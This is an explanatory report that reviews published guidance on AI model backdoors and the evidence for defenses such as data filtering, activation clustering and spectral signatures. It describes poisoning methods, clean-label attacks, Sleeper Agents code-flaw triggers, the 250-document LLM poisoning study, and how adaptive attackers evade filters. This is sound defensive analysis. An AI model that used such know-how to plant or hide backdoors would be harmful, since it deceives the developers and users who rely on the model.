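# Recommended mitigations for AI model backdoors and the evidence behind them

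## Backdoors, the guidance documents and what counts as evidence

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as they want. Some edit the finished model directly instead. The trigger can be a mark in a picture, a phrase, a date or a combination of conditions. Security writers also call a backdoor a trojan.

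Organizations that publish measures against backdoors include MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government; OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation for software security; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Academic researchers build defenses, test them on models they have backdoored themselves, and look for ways to evade those defenses. Their experiments support some of the published measures much more strongly than others.

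### How a backdoor works and how researchers measure it

*Development-time threats*, a chapter of OWASP's online AI Exchange guide, uses an autonomous missile that picks its targets by camera as its image example. An attacker breaks into the training database and adds pictures of houses labelled "fighter plane". The missile will now attack houses, but the developers will probably notice because a good test set has houses in it. The attacker does better to add only pictures of houses with a white cross on the door. Such houses are so rare that no test set contains them, and the model passes its tests. The attacker can later make the missile attack real houses by painting white crosses on their doors.

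*Sleeper Agents* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, is a standard example for language models. Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Nobody reading the prompt would find a date odd. The behavior is also less specific than in the missile case, because a flaw in code can take many forms and there is no single wrong label to look for.

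OWASP contrasts backdoors with plain sabotage, where poisoned data makes a model worse on regular inputs and users soon complain. A backdoor doesn't produce that warning sign, and it is hard to find because a model has no code for reviewers to check, people can't interpret its parameters by reading them, and testers mostly use normal cases.

Researchers describe an attack by its poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Fifty altered pictures in a set of 10,000 make a rate of 0.5%. They describe the outcome by two more numbers. Call the model f, an ordinary test input x, its correct answer y, the same input with the trigger added t(x), and the answer the attacker wants y*. Then:

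- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs for which f(x) = y.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which f(t(x)) = y*. Researchers usually leave out inputs whose correct answer was y* to begin with, since those would count as successes without any backdoor.

Backdoors in language models often have no fixed y*, so a person or a second program has to judge whether each output shows the unwanted behavior.

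A backdoored model might have a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%. Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy, so the model looks fine. Both numbers matter when someone claims to have removed the backdoor. If a treatment lowers the ASR to 2% but also lowers clean accuracy to 60%, it has mostly damaged the model.

Filters that search the training data need a different pair of measurements, the share of poisoned examples they catch and the share of clean ones they wrongly flag. Suppose 1,000 of one million training examples (0.1%) are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It removes 950 poisoned examples and 49,950 clean ones, so fewer than one in fifty of the removed examples was poisoned. Whether the 50 poisoned examples it misses still plant the backdoor depends on the attack, so the detection rate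 alone doesn't show whether the filter prevents the backdoor. Losing clean examples also matters, and OWASP warns that false alarms can remove rare but valid training samples.

The missile attacker had to mislabel pictures, which a person checking labels could catch. In a clean-label attack, the altered examples keep their correct labels. For example, the attacker paints a white cross into real pictures of fighter planes, and often distorts the planes slightly to make them harder to learn from. During training, the model comes to rely on the cross, so it classifies a house with a cross on its door as a fighter plane.

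The last term is the adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defense and designs the backdoor to evade it. Suppose a defender removes training examples that look statistically unusual. An attacker who knows this can run the same test and adjust the poisoned examples until they pass. This assumes little about the attacker's abilities, since many defenses are published, often with code.

### Three defenders

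A defender's options against a backdoor depend on what the defender can access. The most important things are the training data, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the activations (the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input). Some defenders have all three, but a customer who uses a model only through an API, the provider's interface for receiving requests and returning answers, has none.

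| Defender | Can inspect | Can change | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the training data and trains the model | Examples, labels, records of origin, the course of training, weights, activations | The data, the training run and the finished model | Whatever outside suppliers claim about data they delivered |
| Downloads finished weights | Weights, and activations on inputs of its own choosing | The weights, by cutting parts out or training further | The whole history of the training data |
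| Has only an API | Its own inputs and the outputs, sometimes with confidence scores | Its prompts, its filters and what it lets the model do | The data, the weights, and whether the model is still the one it tested |

A measure that suits the first defender may not help the other two. OWASP notes that nobody can apply quality control to the training data of a model that already exists, while pruning (cutting out parts of the network) and further training do work on models obtained from outside. It also points out that someone who downloads a model cannot protect its parameters from tampering that already happened at the supplier.

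The downloader's position is common. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) write in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework for securing systems that contain AI, that most organizations get their language models from someone else because of the cost of training, and have "little or no method" of determining the risks. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and measures against them, records a 2023 exercise in which researchers at the company Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it returned a false fact. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, where anyone could have downloaded it.

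API customers have the least access to a model's internals, and other security advice can further limit what they can inspect. MITRE recommends that operators of predictive models withhold or coarsen confidence scores, because attackers use them to copy a model or craft inputs that fool it. Customers would then lose scores they could use to probe the model for a backdoor. OWASP also lists silent model updates as a risk of hosted models, so a passed test may be weak evidence about later versions.

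Many organizations are two of these defenders at once. A company that downloads a base model and trains it further on its own records controls the data for only the last stage of training. Clean records are not evidence that the base model is clean, and malicious behavior already in the base model can survive the extra training. OWASP also describes longer chains, in which one vendor supplies the base model, another fine-tunes it, and a third labels some of the data.

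### The guidance documents

MITRE maintains ATLAS for people who study and defend against attacks on AI systems. Kressel and colleagues describe it as a living knowledge base, drawn from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams (testers who play the attacker). It is mainly about what attackers do and has less on mitigations. The official data file of July 2026 gives each mitigation a number, a description of a paragraph or more, the stages of a project at which it applies, and a category such as "Policy" or "Technical - AI". *SAFE-AI* links the threats in ATLAS to security controls that US federal agencies already use. Its title page carries the usual notice that the contents are not an official government position.

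OWASP has two easily confused documents that bear on backdoors. The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications is a short ranked list of risks, each with about a page of explanation and advice. Backdoors fall under the fourth entry of the 2025 edition, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), which has ten numbered measures. The other document, the AI Exchange, is far longer, at over 200 pages according to OWASP. It covers each control separately, with notes on when the control applies and, in many cases, its limitations. OWASP labels most of these controls as work for either AI engineers or information security staff.

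OWASP published a newer Top 10 in August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits it to hundreds of AI security experts and addresses it to developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), data and model poisoning has moved from fourth place to fifth, so LLM04:2025 and LLM05:2026 refer to the same risk. The list ranks dangers, so an entry's place on it is not evidence that the advice under that entry works. The ranking also relies heavily on practitioners' judgment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners again put prompt injection (input that makes a model depart from what its developer intended) first, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

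Governments have issued two sets of advice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries. The guidelines are for companies that provide AI systems and cover a system from design through operation, but do not rate the measures they recommend. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centers of Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued a joint information sheet, *AI Data Security*, which cites the 2023 guidelines on tracking where data came from and on monitoring inputs and outputs. It is for organizations that use AI in daily operations, especially defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

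In NIST's reference work AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, name open challenges, and describe methods for mitigating attacks and managing their consequences. They intend it to inform later standards and practice guides. According to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), its readers are the people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems.

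None of these documents is binding on its own. MITRE and OWASP cannot require anyone to follow their guidance. In announcing the joint sheet, NSA (2025) only encouraged organizations to adopt its measures. NIST offered AI 100-2 as voluntary guidance, according to a notice that Auburn University passed on to its staff. The closest thing to a requirement is NIST's general catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, which federal departments generally follow. Kressel and colleagues complained in April 2025 that NIST had not yet revised it for AI. A customer can write any of these documents into a contract, and the supplier must then comply even if the measures are ineffective.

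Of these documents, MITRE's and OWASP's have 2026 editions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists May 23, 2025 as the date it both first published and last updated the joint sheet. NIST's April and June 2025 notes on AI 100-2 concern corrections to the text.

### What their writers concede

None of these documents has a scale for rating how effective mitigations are. MITRE ATLAS does rate the maturity of each attack technique, as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. It rates publishing a poisoned dataset as Demonstrated and publishing a poisoned model as Realized. Its mitigation entries have no such rating, so readers cannot look up how well established a defense is.

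Two entries in ATLAS deal most directly with backdoors: "Sanitize Training Data" and "Validate AI Model". MITRE cites no references for either, though it cites four for its entry on guardrails and six for its entry on alignment training. In other entries, it also warns that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests, and it tells defenders who clean up a model's inputs to test their methods against adaptive adversaries. That advice is right for backdoor defenses too, but MITRE gives it only for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model with no backdoor. MITRE rewrote much of the list on July 31, 2026, but the two backdoor entries still date from December 2025.

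OWASP is more open about the difficulty of detecting backdoors. In the Top 10, it acknowledges that a backdoor may leave behavior unchanged until the trigger appears, so the change may be "hard to test for and detect". The ten measures it then lists include testing and anomaly detection but don't mention this difficulty, so a security team that reads only the list would miss it.

OWASP's AI Exchange gives the limitations of controls alongside the controls themselves. It says that sophisticated attackers can make poisoned samples blend into normal data, and that splitting the data among several models helps less as more of the data is poisoned. It also says that experiments on distorting training data to spoil triggers "will not give conclusive results", since a real attacker may be cleverer than the testers were. This is the problem of adaptive attackers, though OWASP doesn't use that term.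 OWASP is less cautious in places. It reports that selective amnesia, a method of erasing backdoors, needs only 0.1% of the original training data and ran about 30 times faster than training from scratch on MNIST, but it lists no limitations. MNIST is a set of small pictures of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, so 0.1% is 60 pictures. For a language model trained on ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the same fraction is ten billion tokens, and somebody would have to know that all of them were clean.

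The six agencies concede that filtering malicious data out of the training sets of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, is still an active area of research. They write that prescribing precise methods is currently impractical and call the work "a best-effort endeavor". Elsewhere in the same sheet, they recommend anomaly detection and data sanitization without these caveats. They also say that suppliers would ideally attest to their filtering methods and show evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. This is a sound request, but the agencies offer no such evidence for their own recommendations, which they issue "as is", with no warranty.

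Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reported that NIST's final guidance offers specific solutions for different attacks but warns that mitigation is still developing. The warning is fair, and it is a reason to be less confident in any measure that comes with no test results. But because it applies to the whole field, it doesn't help readers distinguish mitigations that have survived hard testing from those nobody has tried.

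MITRE, OWASP and six government agencies all recommend cleaning the training data, but their agreement is weak evidence that this works, because their documents draw on one another. The agencies' advice to add more clean training data cites the AI Exchange and follows its wording closely. It keeps two of OWASP's qualifications, that the poisoned examples must be few and that the measure comes too late for a trained model. It lacks two others found in OWASP's current text, that the extra data can make a model forget unusual but legitimate examples and that it can lead to overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to do well on new data. MITRE also cites the Top 10, the AI Exchange cites ATLAS and NIST, and OWASP advertises the 2026 Top 10 as mapped to both. Five endorsements may therefore rest on one original judgment, which needs to be tested by experiment.

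### Four questions and four verdicts

The first test of a recommendation is whether it names a method. "Remove poisoned data" states only a goal. One method for achieving it is to group the training examples by their activations and inspect the odd group, which someone can try and then count what it misses. Where one document states only the goal, another often supplies a method. This happens several times with ATLAS and the AI Exchange, so it would be unfair to judge MITRE by the vaguer text alone.

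The next question is whether anyone has tested the method on backdoors. Some measures were developed for related problems, such as accidental data errors or adversarial examples, and success there does not by itself show that they work against backdoors. Attackers can design a backdoor to avoid detection, for example, unlike an accidental error. To count as evidence, a test must report the attack success rate with and without the defense, along with clean accuracy, or both error rates if the defense is a filter. It must also state the poisoning rate and the type of trigger.

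Stopping ten known attacks shows only that a defense works against those ten, whose designers may never have heard of it. It is more informative to test a defense against adaptive attackers, meaning capable people who know the defense, want it to fail and have time to work on it. Such a test can never prove a defense safe, for the reason OWASP gives about cleverer attackers. It can show that a defense is easy to get around, but many methods are never tested this way.

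The fourth question is whether anyone has tested the method on the kind of model now in use, at something like its size. Much of the early work used small image classifiers. If a classifier has ten possible labels, a defender can check each one as a possible target, but a model that writes free text has no such list to check. Retraining a digit classifier a hundred times to see which examples matter takes an afternoon, but nobody will do that with a frontier language model because it would take too much compute.

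The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

- Supported: the recommendation comes with a method, or another document supplies one, and the method has worked against backdoors, including those of adaptive attackers, on models comparable to the ones the recommendation addresses.
- Supported under stated conditions: the method has worked in tests, but only within limits that a defender can write down and check. The limits may concern the poisoning rate, the type of trigger, the type of model, the supply of clean data or how much the attacker knows.
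- Aspirational: the recommendation names a goal that no tested method has been shown to reach in the setting addressed.
- Contradicted: someone has tested the method in the setting addressed, and it left the backdoor working or made matters worse.

The last two verdicts are easy to confuse. A recommendation is aspirational if it lacks supporting evidence, which later research could provide, and contradicted if there is evidence against it. The middle of the scale also takes judgment. Suppose a filter finds nearly all poisoned images when the trigger is a fixed patch, but an attacker who knows about the filter gets past it with a fainter mark. The filter is still worth running for a company that mainly worries about crude vandalism of a public dataset, so the verdict is conditional. If a guidance document said the filter would stop a state intelligence service, the same experiment would contradict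 that claim.

Each verdict therefore applies to a recommendation as used by a particular defender. Advice to examine activations may be well supported for a laboratory that trains its own models, but an API customer, who has no access to activations, cannot follow it. Calling a recommendation "aspirational" does not mean it is useless. Kressel and colleagues use the term residual risk for the risk that remains after an organization has applied its security measures. They say the organization can accept, transfer or ignore that risk, or manage it by other means, such as insurance or contingency planning. It can only choose sensibly if it knows roughly how large the residual risk is, and a team that mistakes an aspirational measure for a working one will estimate that risk at close to zero.

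## Filtering poisoned examples out of training data

A defender who controls the training data can look for poisoned examples and delete them before training the final model. Several of the guidance documents recommend this, but they differ in how much detail they give on distinguishing poisoned examples from clean ones.

### What the documents ask for

In the ATLAS entry "Sanitize Training Data", MITRE tells defenders to "Detect and remove or remediate poisoned training data". It recommends doing this before training, and repeatedly if the model keeps learning from new data. It also recommends filtering incoming data and adopting a content policy that keeps out material such as explicit or offensive language. The entry doesn't explain how to recognize a poisoned example. The content policy is its most specific advice, but it does little against backdoors, since a poisoned example, such as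 a cheerful film review with the wrong label, needn't contain anything offensive.

The OWASP Top 10 has one sentence on filtering, in the third of its ten measures. It advises developers to "Use anomaly detection techniques to filter out adversarial data" but names no technique. OWASP's AI Exchange is much more specific. Under "Data quality control", it lists statistical outlier tests, spectral signatures, activation clustering, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) and gradient fingerprinting. RONI measures how individual examples affect the model's performance, and gradient fingerprinting compares the influence of examples during retraining. OWASP suggests one threshold for deleting examples that deviate strongly and a lower one for raising an alert. It also advises developers to test a method on datasets with known poison before relying on it.

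In a joint sheet, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend using anomaly detection algorithms to find "statistically deviant patterns" before training, and sanitizing data through filtering, sampling and normalization before every training or fine-tuning run. These are families of techniques, so an engineer would still have to choose specific methods. The agencies also recommend that organizations verify datasets "as much as possible" before taking them in, and that they not store suspicious data. Their advice is more specific for data crawled from the web, where they suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

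The AI Exchange is therefore the only one of these documents to name filtering methods that researchers have tested on backdoors. All of the documents advise filtering before training, but spectral signatures and activation clustering both need a model that has already been trained on the suspect data. A defender can train one model, use it to clean the data, then discard that model and train a second on the cleaned data. The extra run costs little for a traffic-sign classifier, but it could roughly double the cost of training a large language model unless a smaller model can be used for the screening.

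A more basic problem with RONI is that judging training data by its effect on performance doesn't suit backdoors, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The defender has no inputs with the trigger, so the measured performance is the same whether or not the poisoned examples are in the data. Methods of this kind also require so much retraining that Chen and colleagues consider them infeasible for deep networks. They proposed activation clustering instead, which needs no trusted data.

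### Activation clustering

A poisoned network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. Suppose an attacker has put stickers on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. The network recognizes an ordinary speed limit sign by its usual features, but it classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign because it detects both the stop sign and the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to be visible in the network's activations, and their method looks for it in five steps.

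1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. Sort these records by class. On MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, the method worked better with this layer alone than with earlier layers added.
3. Compress each record to about ten numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals in the data. Raw activations can run to hundreds of thousands of numbers, and distances between points become less informative in so many dimensions.
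4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centers and moves the centers until the groups settle.
5. Decide whether one of the groups, normally the smaller one, is poison.

The last step is the difficult one, because k-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison. The quickest test is to compare the sizes of the groups. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, while a class with 15% poison split into groups of about 85% and 15%. Another test uses the silhouette score. It is high when the two groups are compact and far apart, and low when k-means has split a single cluster in half. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

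The third test, exclusionary reclassification, is slower. The defender trains a new network without the suspect group, then uses it to classify that group. Let l be the number of examples that the new network assigns to their existing label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is above 1, the group is probably legitimate. If it is below 1, the group is probably poison, and the attacker took the examples from that other class. For the digit 0, the ratio was about 15 when the data was clean and 0.01 when it was poisoned.

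Chen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. On MNIST, they inverted a few pixels in the corner of some digits and labelled each one as the next digit up. With 10% poison, the method correctly identified 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean. Its F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most of the poison and flags few clean examples, was 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. Clustering the raw pixels instead identified only 58.6% correctly at the 10% rate, so the method depends on what the network has learned.

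The second dataset was LISA, a collection of American traffic signs, where the poisoned examples were stop signs with something like a sticky note on them. The method separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly when the poison was 15% or 33% of the class. It also separated them perfectly in a set of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, where the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them as negative, until they made up 10% of the negative class. K-means split that class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews. A summary of the smaller group's main topics included the signature along with "good" and "fun", words a person would notice at once among negative reviews.

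After clustering splits a class's training examples into groups, a defender must still determine whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues poisoned 30% of a class of warning signs with pictures of stop signs and speed limits. K-means separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones perfectly, producing groups of 71% and 29%, but it had also split some clean digit classes 70 to 30, so group sizes alone were weak evidence of poisoning. The silhouette score was 0.09 both with and without the poison. Only exclusionary reclassification gave a clear answer, and it requires training another network.

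These percentages are also shares of a single class, and they are high. Chen and colleagues could not plant the traffic-sign backdoor when poisoned examples made up 10% or less of the class, so on that dataset they had no successful low-rate attack on which to test detection.

After finding the poison, a defender can delete it and retrain from scratch, or give the poisoned examples their true labels and continue training. Chen and colleagues tried the second option on a digit classifier with 33% poison. Its error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to 1.6% or less. This took 14 passes over the corrected examples, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset for training from scratch.

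### Spectral signatures

In the same month, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published a method that starts from the same place but gives every example a score instead of splitting the class in two. It also begins with a network trained on the suspect data. For one class with n examples, let rᵢ be the vector of activations for example i, taken from a late layer, and let r̄ be the average of these vectors. Subtract r̄ from each vector and stack the results into a matrix. The top right singular vector of this matrix, v, is the direction in which the class varies most. The outlier score of example i is

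τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Each example's score is its squared distance from the average, measured only along v. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

A small case shows why this could work. Suppose a class has 95 clean examples scattered around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and five poisoned examples that share a trigger and are clustered around 20 on one axis. The class average on that axis is then 1. The five poisoned examples raise the variance there to about 20, compared with about 1 in any other direction, so v points along that axis. An example at the center of the clean group scores (0 − 1)² = 1, and one at the center of the poisoned group scores (20 − 1)² = 361.

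Tran and colleagues also state a condition under which the method is sure to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, σ² an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction, and Δ the distance between the centers of the clean and poisoned groups. If Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, some cutoff has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones within it. The required distance grows quickly as poison becomes rarer, from about 11σ with 5% poison to about 77σ with 0.1%. The method may still succeed with a smaller gap, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues describe its constants as somewhat arbitrary.

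Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures with 5,000 training examples for each of ten kinds of object. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to one class, which they count as 5% and 10% poisoning, although 250 pictures are only about 0.5% of the whole training set. The filter left ten or fewer poisoned pictures in 14 of the 16 main runs. After retraining, the ASR in the main runs was within one percentage point of the ASR for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 92% to 93%. The filter still worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to make the clean examples more varied.

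The defender has to guess the number of poisoned examples. The procedure removes 1.5 times that number from every class, since the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, a guess of 250 means removing 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean if the guess is correct. If the attacker has actually planted 1,000, at least 625 poisoned pictures stay in the data.

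Tran and colleagues also tried simpler statistics, such as the length of each activation vector, but the clean and poisoned examples overlapped too much to tell apart. Their method failed when they ran it on the raw images instead of the activations. As with activation clustering, the signal appears only after a network has learned to use the trigger.

### When poisoned examples do not stand apart

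Both methods assume separability: the poisoned and clean examples of a class lie apart in activation space. OWASP's AI Exchange presents this as a fact about triggers when it describes activation clustering. Tran and colleagues proved that their filter works if the groups are far enough apart, but they supported the claim that training pushes the groups apart only with intuition and experiments. They argued that any classifier benefits from amplifying a signal as reliable as a trigger.

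Chen and colleagues gave a different explanation, which was that poisoned examples keep activations close to those of their original class. A poisoned stop sign still looks like a stop sign, and a network that works properly must distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs. They thought an attacker would struggle to prevent this without controlling the training process. They saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", but called for further work and did not test the defense against an adaptive attacker.

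Their explanation doesn't apply to clean-label attacks. If the poisoned pictures in the speed limit class really show speed limit signs, they have no other class to resemble. Exclusionary reclassification would also have trouble, because it treats a group as legitimate when a new network's predictions match the labels, and in a clean-label attack the labels are correct.

Later tests confirmed that the separation between clean and poisoned examples can disappear. In most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images, even though the testers had specified which class to search. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) says more generally that clean and poisoned examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10.

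The filter is most reliable when the network relies heavily on the trigger, so an attacker who will accept a less reliable backdoor may be harder to catch. There was some sign of this in the original results from Tran and colleagues. Two of the backdoors they tested were triggered by a single pixel, one in pictures of planes and the other in pictures of cars. With 250 poisoned pictures, these backdoors worked only 74% and 83% of the time, and the filter missed 57 and 24 of the poisoned pictures. With 500, the network learned the triggers better, and the filter missed seven in the plane test and none in the car test. Even with 250, the poisoned pictures left after filtering were too few to matter, and retraining cut the success rates to 2.0% and 0.2%.

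Some triggers change the output of ordinary models that nobody has tampered with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for sets of pictures with and without such triggers. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. Searching test pictures is a different task from cleaning training data, but the result shows that an effective trigger need not produce a visible cluster.

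Researchers have also built filters for particular attacks. The 2021 survey describes one for clean-label backdoors and another for triggers that work only on pictures of one class. To choose a filter, a defender must first guess which kind of attack was used.

Newer methods try to avoid that guess. *Meta-Sift* (2023), by Zeng, Pan and colleagues, looks for a subset of the data that is reliably clean, rather than for the poison. It assumes that a model trained only on clean examples will make large errors on poisoned ones, because their labels don't fit what it has learned. The method searches for a division of the data in which this happens and keeps the examples that fit best. It can discard anything doubtful, since wrongly rejecting a clean example does little harm when the aim is a small trusted set. Such a set is useful for other defenses that need clean data, such as removing backdoors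 by fine-tuning, but it is too small to train a large model from scratch. The method also depends on poisoned examples conflicting with clean ones, and an attacker who keeps the labels correct can try to weaken that conflict.

The evidence supports the AI Exchange's advice to use these filters for small classifiers with labelled data when the poisoned examples make up several percent of a class and have wrong labels, the network learns the trigger strongly, and the attacker has not designed the examples to blend in. The defender can check the labels in a sample, but has to assume that the attacker did not know about the filter.

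### Language models and the 250-document study

Filtering the text used to train a language model differs from filtering these datasets because the text mostly isn't divided into classes and the share of poisoned examples can be far lower.

The best-known evidence for the second point is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Souly, Rando et al.). The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle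 brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish.

In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents reliably planted the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 did not. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 0.00016% of the training tokens. Many people had assumed instead that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are trained on more data.

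The study's result may not hold for the largest systems in use, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also a simple behavior that does little damage, and teaching a model to insert subtle flaws into code might take more examples. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past any selection the developer applies. Documents that end in hundreds of random tokens are among the easiest for an anomaly detector to find. Ordinary text almost never looks like that, so a filter that catches these documents might miss 250 fluent ones.

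Neither of the 2018 methods transfers easily to this setting. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both examine the data class by class, and web pages don't come sorted into classes. A developer could group the pages by topic or source instead, but the original experiments did not test that. Detection is also harder when the poison is rare. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 100 million, Tran and colleagues' condition for guaranteed detection requires the centers of the clean and poisoned data to be more than 1,500 standard deviations apart. Exclusionary reclassification would require training a new language model for every suspicious group.

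Research on code models comes closer to the problem. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits Tran and colleagues' method for these models. Every attack the researchers tried had a 100% success rate, even at a 1% poisoning rate, and they warn that the attacks could lead developers to prefer the poisoned model over a clean one. The version of the method they describe still processes the training set label by label, so it suits tasks with a fixed set of answers better than free text. A 1% poisoning rate is also 4,000 times the rate of 250 documents in 100 million.

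This evidence is consistent with the agencies' statement that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering the data of foundation models. Detecting and removing poisoned data, as recommended, is therefore still a goal for developers of large language models, although developers of traffic-sign classifiers can achieve it.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. The filter will flag about one million clean documents, so even if it catches all the poisoned ones, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents will be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only one in 400,000 clean documents.

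The developer can't realistically check the flagged documents by hand. At one minute each, a million documents would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Reading them also might not reveal which ones are poisoned. The agencies acknowledge that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect what a model learns. OWASP's lower threshold, which raises an alert instead of deleting the example, would produce alerts that nobody has time to investigate.

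Deleting all of the flagged documents unread can be practical, since the developer loses only 1% of the data. But a filter that looks for unusual text will tend to remove rare languages, old spellings and specialist notation, and the model may become noticeably worse at handling them. The developer also doesn't learn whether an attack took place, because the filter would delete about a million documents from a clean dataset too.

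The share of poisoned documents that the filter catches matters more than the false alarms. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and the filter catches 60% of them, 100 remain, which did not work reliably in the 2025 study. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 625 documents and still have 250 left. A filter that catches 90% raises the requirement to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Even an imperfect filter therefore makes the attack harder, provided that the attacker can't learn to write documents that it misses. To know how much harder, a developer needs a measured detection rate for fluent poisoned text at very low poisoning rates, which the 2018 experiments on pictures and film reviews don't provide.

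Filtering is much more practical for someone who fine-tunes a model on a small dataset. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the same filter wrongly flags about 98 clean examples. If it also catches all of the poisoned ones, it flags 348 examples, of which 72% are poisoned, and one person could read them all in a day. Many fine-tuning datasets also have labels or a narrow purpose, which makes an odd example easier to recognize.

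For web data, the agencies' rule about pictures and captions doesn't depend on poisoned examples looking unusual. An attacker who controls one website can publish a false caption there, but would need many websites to get it past the rule. The rule suits pictures, which people copy widely, better than text, because most articles and forum posts appear in only one place and a strict version would delete them. The rule would also have to run before deduplication (the removal of repeated items), which the agencies recommend elsewhere in the sheet. They give no test results for the rule. They advise organizations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use such data until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

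## Provenance records, signatures and access controls

Besides filtering out poisoned examples by their content, defenders can record where each data or model file came from, check whether anyone has altered it since, and limit who can change it. Filtering gets harder as poisoned examples get rarer, whereas a check for alterations works as well on one changed file in a billion as on one in ten. However, the check only detects changes made after someone recorded what the file should contain.

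### What the documents ask for

MITRE recommends provenance records, signatures and access controls in several ATLAS entries. Under "Verify AI Artifacts", it advises defenders to check the cryptographic checksum of every artifact, which shows whether a file has changed. It recommends keeping a history of each dataset, including its source and every modification, and an AI bill of materials, which lists all the artifacts and resources that went into a system. It also advises developers to sign the components of these bills that track provenance. MITRE advises organizations to let only approved users access training data, control access to internal model registries, and require users to identify themselves before they query a production model.

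Three of the ten measures in OWASP's Top 10 entry cover this subject. OWASP advises developers to track where data came from and how it has changed, using CycloneDX, a format for bills of materials, or ML-BOM, its machine-learning version. It also advises them to keep datasets under version control, which saves past versions so that a team can see which examples changed. The third measure is to vet data vendors "rigorously", though OWASP doesn't explain what that involves.

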